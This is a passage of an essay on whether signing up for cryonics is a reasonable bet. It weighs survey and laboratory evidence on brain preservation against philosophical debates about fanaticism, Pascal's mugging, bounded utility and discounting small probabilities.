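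Alexander's explanation was that veterans were more willing to take a long shot with a positive expected value. But among the veterans in the 2013 data, Mitchell Porter found that those who had signed up gave an average estimate of 26 per cent, against 12 per cent for those who had not, as Hanson's calculation would predict.

However, the estimate is clearly not the only influence on whether people sign up. Across the surveys from 2009 to 2014, the median estimate was 10 per cent. By Hanson's valuation, that chance of revival is worth $250,000, yet most respondents had not signed up.

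### Evidence about preservation

Kaufman's 95 per cent came largely from a LessWrong comment by a neuroscientist who studies synapses, the junctions between brain cells. The neuroscientist wrote that freezing distorts the synaptic membrane and that information about the strength of the connections is then irretrievably lost. Yudkowsky and others replied that this showed only how hard the damage would be to repair in place. They argued that establishing information-theoretic death would require showing that two different minds could leave the same frozen remains.

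A survey of 312 neuroscientists now provides better evidence than a single comment. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 33 who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 from a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They asked about *aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation*, in which chemicals fix the brain's proteins in place before cooling, and told respondents to assume that the procedure had gone perfectly.

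The median respondent gave a 41 per cent chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 40 per cent for a more demanding outcome, an emulation that reproduces the original's long-term memory behaviour, and 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the living brain's activity. Answers to the first question clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so the median does not reflect a consensus.

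Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the conference group responded, and one author works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer. Even so, the survey makes Hanson's critic look extreme. The critic's figures for brain models and preserved detail multiply to one in 20,000, while Hanson's multiply to 40 per cent, the same as the neuroscientists' median for emulation. But Hanson estimated the usual quality of freezing, and the neuroscientists assumed a different method and no mistakes.

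Doctors are more doubtful. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that 334 American physicians gave a median probability of 25.5 per cent that ideal preservation would keep enough information for revival.

Laboratory work bears more directly on the claim that cold ruins synapses. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) describes cooling slices of the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, to −196 °C in a glass-like state without ice. After rewarming, the neurons fired and their synapses could still strengthen with use, a process that neuroscientists think underlies learning. When the team preserved whole brains inside the skull, about one attempt in three gave usable tissue.

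This is evidence that deep cooling does not necessarily destroy working synapses. The team did not test whether memories survived, and the tissue came from healthy mice. German and colleagues say the implications for cryonics are limited because their experiment did not reproduce the changes that happen around death.

Nectome, a company working on those changes, describes its method in *Less Dead* as "a non-Pascal's wager version of cryonics". Future Timeline (2026) reports that a Nectome team preserved the fine structure of a whole pig brain, including synapses, with a procedure designed for use after physician-assisted death. According to *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), the team found that it has to start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, before clotting blocks the vessels. The procedure therefore makes preservation more likely to succeed for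 someone who can plan their death, but does much less for someone who dies suddenly or alone.

Even with better preservation, the other steps needed for revival could still fail. If Kaufman replaced his 5 per cent estimate for preservation with the neuroscientists' 40 per cent, his overall estimate of the chance of revival would rise from one in 1,500 to about one in 188. On Hanson's valuation, that chance would be worth $13,300.

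### The chance that anyone keeps the body

Hanson's *Cryonics Chances* (July 2024) reports polls about eight steps needed for revival. The respondents' median for all eight succeeding was 0.063 per cent, which would make signing up worth about $1,600 on his earlier valuation. They were most doubtful that cryonics organisations would last long enough (a median of 2.7 per cent), and then that freezing saves enough information (8.5 per cent).

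Some of the other figures in the post look wrong. Hanson gives medians of about 69, 69, 72 and 81 per cent as the chances of *failure* at four more steps, but the chances of success at all six steps would then multiply to about 0.001 per cent, far below the 0.099 per cent he reports for all eight. If the four figures are chances of success, the product for the six steps is 0.064 per cent, so he may have reversed them. In that case, his suggestion that better information could double the perceived chance of success at each of the four steps cannot be right, because doubling any of these figures gives more than 100 per cent.

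Hanson's proposal about storage does not depend on those figures. Chemical fixation could preserve a brain at close to room temperature, so it might survive in a casket or a hidden container after the organisation failed. Hanson supposes that this would lower the chance of saving enough information from 8.5 to 5 per cent but raise the chance of lasting long enough from 2.7 to 50 per cent, an elevenfold gain when combined. The 50 per cent is a guess, and the gain would raise the median respondent's estimate only to about 0.7 per cent. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page lists chemical fixation of the brain at $45,000, and on Hanson's valuation that price is justified only if the chance of success is at least 1.8 per cent. Hanson acknowledges that fixation also makes it harder to restart the original tissue, so it is a worse choice for anyone who agrees with Caplan about emulations.

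## When does betting on a small probability become fanatical?

On Hanson's valuation, a one-in-7.4-million chance of revival is worth 34 cents. An advocate could answer that Hanson values revival too low, since a revived person might live for a billion years, or a billion billion. If a bigger prize can make up for any drop in probability, no estimate is low enough to make cryonics a bad bet, and the comparison with Pascal is fair.

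### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of reasoning through *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for money and promises a fantastic reward in return. The example grew out of informal discussions, including a 2007 post by Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version in 2009. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), the stranger offers to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension.

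Suppose handing over the money is as bad as losing one happy day. The stranger offers a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days, so paying has positive expected utility if the chance that the stranger is honest is above one in 10¹⁸. If the victim puts that chance at one in 10²⁰, the stranger can raise the offer to 10²¹ days.

One reply is that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability may fall faster than the offer rises. Hanson suggested that when the stranger claims power over huge numbers of people, the probability should shrink in proportion to the number, because few people can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. But Kosonen points out that having great influence over one's own future is less surprising. The prize in cryonics is also one's own future, so Hanson's reply does little to counter an advocate who keeps promising more years.

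*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) states the general principle behind paying the mugger, called fanaticism: for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

Expected utility theory implies this if value has no upper limit. The gamble is worth ε × *V*, which exceeds *v* whenever *V* exceeds *v*/ε. If each year of life counts equally, a one-in-a-trillion chance of living for more than 50 trillion years is better than 50 more years for certain, although anyone who takes the gamble will almost certainly die at once.

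### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving them 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

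A theory of value has three ways to deal with this:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the last ticket. Recklessness is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- A *timid* theory rejects some swap along the way, which means that a tiny fall in probability can outweigh any increase in the prize, however large.
- A *non-transitive* theory approves of every swap but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. It gives up the principle that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C.

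If some increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability, a finite number of swaps can lower the probability from certainty to any level above zero. By transitivity, the last ticket is then better than the first. Wilkinson uses the same argument but admits that a doubter may find it easier to reject one of the swaps than to accept fanaticism.

His stronger arguments are about what else the doubter has to give up. Kosonen sets out a version very close to one of them, and it works with quite ordinary numbers. A safe option creates one happy life for certain. A risky option has a 10 per cent chance of creating 11 happy lives and otherwise creates none. Meanwhile a distant planet, which nobody here can affect, has a 10 per cent chance of containing no happy lives and a 9 per cent chance each of containing one, two, three and so on up to ten. Suppose the risky option succeeds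 in exactly those cases where the planet has none. These are the chances for the total number of happy lives in both places:

| Total happy lives | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The risky option differs only in moving 1 per cent of the probability from one life to eleven, so it is plainly better overall. If the distant planet is irrelevant to the choice, the risky option must also be better by itself. The same construction works for a chance of one in a billion, with a longer list of possibilities and a bigger prize. Someone who still prefers the safe option must therefore accept that what they should do depends on a planet they cannot affect. Wilkinson's version uses ancient Egypt instead of a planet, so a person might have to study Egyptology before deciding where to give money.

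This isn't decisive, because fanaticism has similar problems. Kosonen describes a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ happy lives, where *n* is the number of flips. The game's expected value is infinite, so a fanatic prefers a ticket to any prize it could win. Suppose the fanatic holds a slightly better ticket, which adds one life to every prize. Whatever prize it wins, they will pay $100 to exchange that prize for an ordinary ticket. Knowing this, they will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, even though they could have kept the better ticket for free by refusing both offers. Kosonen concludes that there are strong arguments on both sides.

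Wilkinson's most important concession for cryonics is that he defends fanaticism only for moral choices. The philosopher Bradley Monton argued that people live only once, so they cannot count on their gambles averaging out. Wilkinson thinks this argument has little force when countless people are making choices that affect the whole world, but that it "does seem like good reason" to reject fanatical advice about one's own life. Signing up for cryonics is usually a choice about one's own life, and it is a single bet, which is a reason for caution on Monton's argument.

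But Monton's argument does not specify how small a chance must be before someone may disregard it. A person can have a heart operation only once, too, but that does not make a 5 per cent chance of surviving worthless.

### A limit on how good a life can be

The most conventional way to avoid fanaticism is *bounded utility*, the view that no outcome can be worth more than some limit *M*. A bet that means giving up value *c* is then worth taking only if the probability of winning is above *c*/*M*.

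Hanson's valuation already has such a limit. Because he discounts future years, success is worth at most $2.5 million to him, even if the revived person lives forever. An advocate therefore cannot justify worse odds by adding another million years. Someone who set the limit 100 times higher, at $250 million, might pay $80,000 for a one in 3,000 chance but not for a one in 4,000 chance. Shaw describes the benefit as "virtually infinite," which sets no minimum probability for paying.

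Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utilities to be bounded, so someone can reject fanaticism without giving up expected utility. Her objections to bounded utilities are mostly ethical. In one example, a coin flip creates many happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. A second gamble creates vastly more happy lives on heads and gives two people headaches on tails. If the happy lives in the first gamble already bring utility close to its upper bound, the extra lives add almost nothing, and the extra headache can make the second gamble worse.

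A limit on value is easier to accept for a single life. It would be strange if the value of saving a stranger depended on how many happy people live in other galaxies, but less strange if the value of a person's next thousand years depended on how many they had already lived. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical even of this limit, though they think a limit is more plausible for years of happy life than for many other goods.

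They find it especially hard to believe that there is a limit on how *bad* things can be, because extra years of misery do not seem to become less bad. This matters for the traps Story described. Suppose a good revival has a 10 per cent chance and can never be worth more than +100, so it adds at most +10 to the expected value of signing up. A one-in-a-million chance of a trap worth −10 million would cancel that. If each year of misery counts as −1, someone in Story's virtual world, which runs at 10,000 times normal speed, would reach −10 million in 1,000 years of ordinary time. Someone who limits the value of good futures but not the badness of terrible ones therefore has a fanatical argument *against* signing up, which no realistic improvement in the odds would answer.

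### Roko's threshold

Another way to avoid fanaticism is *small-probability discounting*, which ignores outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in the eighteenth century, and Monton defends a modern version. It lets us refuse the mugger, because the chance that he has magical powers is far below any sensible threshold.

Roko adopted a rule like this in *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*. He thought he would spend 5 per cent of his income and time on a chance of reaching the utopia in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels if the odds were about 1 in 36, the chance of rolling two sixes. For a still better utopia that fulfilled all his fantasies, he would accept the odds of rolling four sixes, which he rounded to 1 in 1,000. Below that, he wrote, long-term outcomes did not register, and heaven "*could not be good enough*" to change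 his mind.

His own estimate for cryonics was 22.8 per cent, so the rule made no difference to his decision. It would matter a lot to someone with Kaufman's estimates, who would have to give full weight to the 1 in 567 from 2011 but ignore the 1 in 1,500 from 2012, whatever cryonics cost.

The rule also depends on how someone describes the outcomes. Suppose revival has a 1 in 500 chance, which is twice the threshold. A more careful person might divide revival into four outcomes: biological repair within two centuries, biological repair later, computer emulation within two centuries, and emulation later. If each has a 1 in 2,000 chance, all four fall below the threshold, and that person would ignore revival entirely even though its total probability is still 1 in 500.

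Roko could answer that he meant the total chance of revival, but then he needs a rule for which outcomes to group together. Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty is general. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years can also be divided into many slightly different lives, each very improbable. Kosonen also considers ignoring unlikely *states of the world* instead of unlikely outcomes, but that leaves open what counts as one state.

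Beckstead and Thomas suggest avoiding this problem with *tail discounting*, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the rule ignores only the best 1 in 1,000 of the four futures' combined probability and keeps the other 1 in 1,000, which consists of the less attractive revivals. It would also ignore the worst 1 in 1,000, which is where an unlikely trap would be.

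The objection Kosonen emphasizes most is that discounting small probabilities violates *Independence*, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are available only with the same probability. Suppose someone thinks a 1 in 500 chance of revival is worth the price, but cryonics can help them only if they die in a hospital, which has a 1 in 4 chance of happening. Today their overall chance of revival is 1 in 2,000, which they ignore, so they would give up the option of preservation for a dollar. If they later find themselves dying in a hospital, the chance is 1 in 500, and they would pay a lot to get the option back. Kosonen examines *money pumps*, sequences of offers that exploit this kind of inconsistency to leave a person with a sure loss, and concludes that the one based on Independence is a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

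Commenters on Roko's post suggested more charitable readings, one of which treats the threshold as a limit on utility. If no prize is more than 1,000 times as good as losing the stake is bad, then a chance of 1 in 1,000 is never enough. This reading fits Roko's willingness to accept longer odds for a better utopia, up to a point, and it avoids the problem of the four futures, because small chances still add up. But it makes the threshold depend on the size of the stake. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 for a stake of 5 per cent of someone's income and time, then it is 1 in 10,000 for a stake a tenth as large.

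Another commenter thought Roko had chosen the point at which human estimates become too inaccurate to use. On this view, a one-dollar lottery ticket with a known 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a million dollars is worth buying, since its expected value is $100, but a guess of 1 in 10,000 about the far future is not worth acting on. Someone else objected that treating the chance as zero is also an estimate, and not obviously a better one. A further comment gave a reason to lean toward zero. A person can think of a great many incompatible stories that all seem to have "less than one chance in a thousand", but their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so most of them must be far less likely than that.

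### Who decides that a chance is tiny?

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). He wrote that people who organise their lives around an enormous prize at odds of 1 in 10,000 are "almost certainly doomed in practice", and he refused to multiply tiny probabilities by huge impacts. But he also warned that people call a chance tiny without good reason.

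Yudkowsky's example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in the 1930s dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's mistake was the estimate itself, because nothing in physics at the time made a chain reaction unlikely, though most people would take the story as a lesson about multiplying probabilities by stakes. He suspects that Fermi would have said one in ten thousand if he had anticipated Rabi's reply. A rule of ignoring small chances is dangerous for people who can assign a low probability to any unwelcome possibility. Yudkowsky says a popular way to do this is to make a one-sided list of things that must go right.

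The post is consistent with his defence of cryonics in 2009, which relied on the claim that revival has a substantial probability before anyone considers the payoff. A commenter asked about exactly this, having thought that the usual argument for signing up was a tiny probability times a monumental benefit. Another commenter, who had signed up, replied with an estimate:

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.046

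These are the chances that preserving the brain's information preserves the mind, that freezing keeps that information, that a future society can recover it affordably, and that someone keeps the body and chooses to revive it. The member compared the result to health risks that people take seriously, and said that they paid $20 a month but would have waited until they were richer if the cost had been ten times higher. A third person pointed out that the list omits the chance of dying in a way that allows good preservation. Another looked up the causes of death for their own age group and found that more than half were sudden or destructive, compared with about 15 per cent at ages 45 to 54. They had decided not to sign up before 40.

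Fermi's case is only a partial guide to cryonics. A chain reaction depended mainly on one physical fact, and Yudkowsky could reasonably say that physicists should have taken their own theories at face value. Revival also depends on a company or its successors looking after a body for decades or centuries, and no physical theory predicts that. Someone who gives cryonics a very low chance for this reason has not made Fermi's mistake. If Yudkowsky came to share such an estimate, then by his own rule he should not base his plans on being revived.

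### Reversing the bet

A LessWrong user tried to make the choice more vivid with a thought experiment that reverses it. An honest God who can see the future offers someone $100,000. In return, God will kill them immediately if they would eventually have been revived after signing up for cryonics and dying this year. Someone who thinks cryonics has a 5 per cent chance of working would therefore be taking a 5 per cent risk of death for $100,000.

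Declining cryonics is similar, because it saves roughly $100,000 and gives up a 5 per cent chance of living. Anyone who would decline cryonics but refuse God's money has to explain the difference. Accepting the money at 5 per cent means valuing a life at $2 million, close to Hanson's $2.5 million.

The user acknowledged differences between the two cases, including the kind of life at stake, its length and the social drawbacks of signing up. The deal puts at risk a life the person already has, with their family and plans, while cryonics offers an unfamiliar one. So refusing the money doesn't commit anyone to signing up. The thought experiment is better at showing that 5 per cent isn't negligible, since few people would ignore a 5 per cent risk of being killed today.

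One commenter rejected both bets, calling cryonics a Pascal's mugging and the new offer the same mugging in reverse. The commenter said that "the proper response to Pascal's mugging is to not calculate" and would not accept a small sum from God merely because the chance of death was small.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, defends this attitude more generally. It argues that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. That is a reasonable answer to the devil with his 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years. It is less convincing as an answer to God's offer, which involves a sum of money and a probability of death much like those people weigh when they take a dangerous job. Someone who refuses to calculate also still has to accept or decline. If the commenter always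 declines, the choice depends on which option someone happened to present as the default.

### Could a very long life dominate everything else?

In *Prudential Longtermism*, a chapter for an Oxford University Press anthology, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that a small chance of an extremely long life could matter more to a person than everything likely to happen to them. They define prudential longtermism as the view that what we do affects a person's expected well-being mainly through its effects in the far future, which they take to begin 100 years from now. In the weak version, most of the person's expected years of life fall after that point. In the strong version, the expected years after that point outnumber those before it by at least 10,000 to one, which requires a life expectancy of about a million years.

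They start with a treatment that stops ageing. If people still had a 0.13 per cent chance of dying each year, the rate for Americans aged 30 in 2019, they would live for about 770 years on average. For someone who would otherwise have 50 years left, the weak version is true if the treatment has more than an 8 per cent chance of working. They do not apply this calculation to cryonics, but it is easy to adapt. If revival comes more than a century from now and revived people do not age, all 770 years fall in the far future, and the chance of revival has to be above 50/770, or 6.5 per cent. Because this condition demands a fairly high chance of revival, it is not fanatical.

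Gustafsson and Kosonen say that cryonics gives at most the weak version, even combined with anti-ageing treatment, because an accident could still destroy a revived person's brain. To live for a million years on average, people would have to keep that risk below one in a million a year. Cryonics matters more to their argument as a way to "buy us time" until uploading, their term for emulation, becomes possible. An upload might run for a very long time, and people could copy it. If the well-being of every copy counts towards the original person's good, the total could be so large that even a small chance of it would outweigh everything else in the calculation. Their argument depends on this assumption, and someone who thinks that being copied a thousand times is no better than surviving once can reject it.

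In a footnote, the paper accepts that its reasoning may seem fanatical, but replies that people who depart from expected utility theory are vulnerable to money pumps. This is a good reply to Roko's threshold, but it doesn't work against bounded utility, which is compatible with expected utility theory and, according to Kosonen's own thesis, follows from its standard axioms. If there is a limit on how much a person's future can be worth to them, adding more copies will eventually make almost no difference, and a small enough chance will not dominate the decision.

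A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made the more practical objection that people can wait. Anyone alive today will find out within a normal lifetime whether they will live much longer than that, and can start planning for the year 3000 then. Preparing now could waste part of the only life they get. The critic also doubted that funding life-extension research counts as longtermism, since its first effect is to add years within the coming century.

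This is persuasive about most long-range plans, but cryonics is an exception, because nobody can sign up after dying. The critic allows for this in principle by exempting actions that prevent death or the permanent loss of the information in someone's brain. Young people can still put off signing up, like the commenter who chose to wait until 40, but they risk dying first or becoming too ill to buy life insurance.
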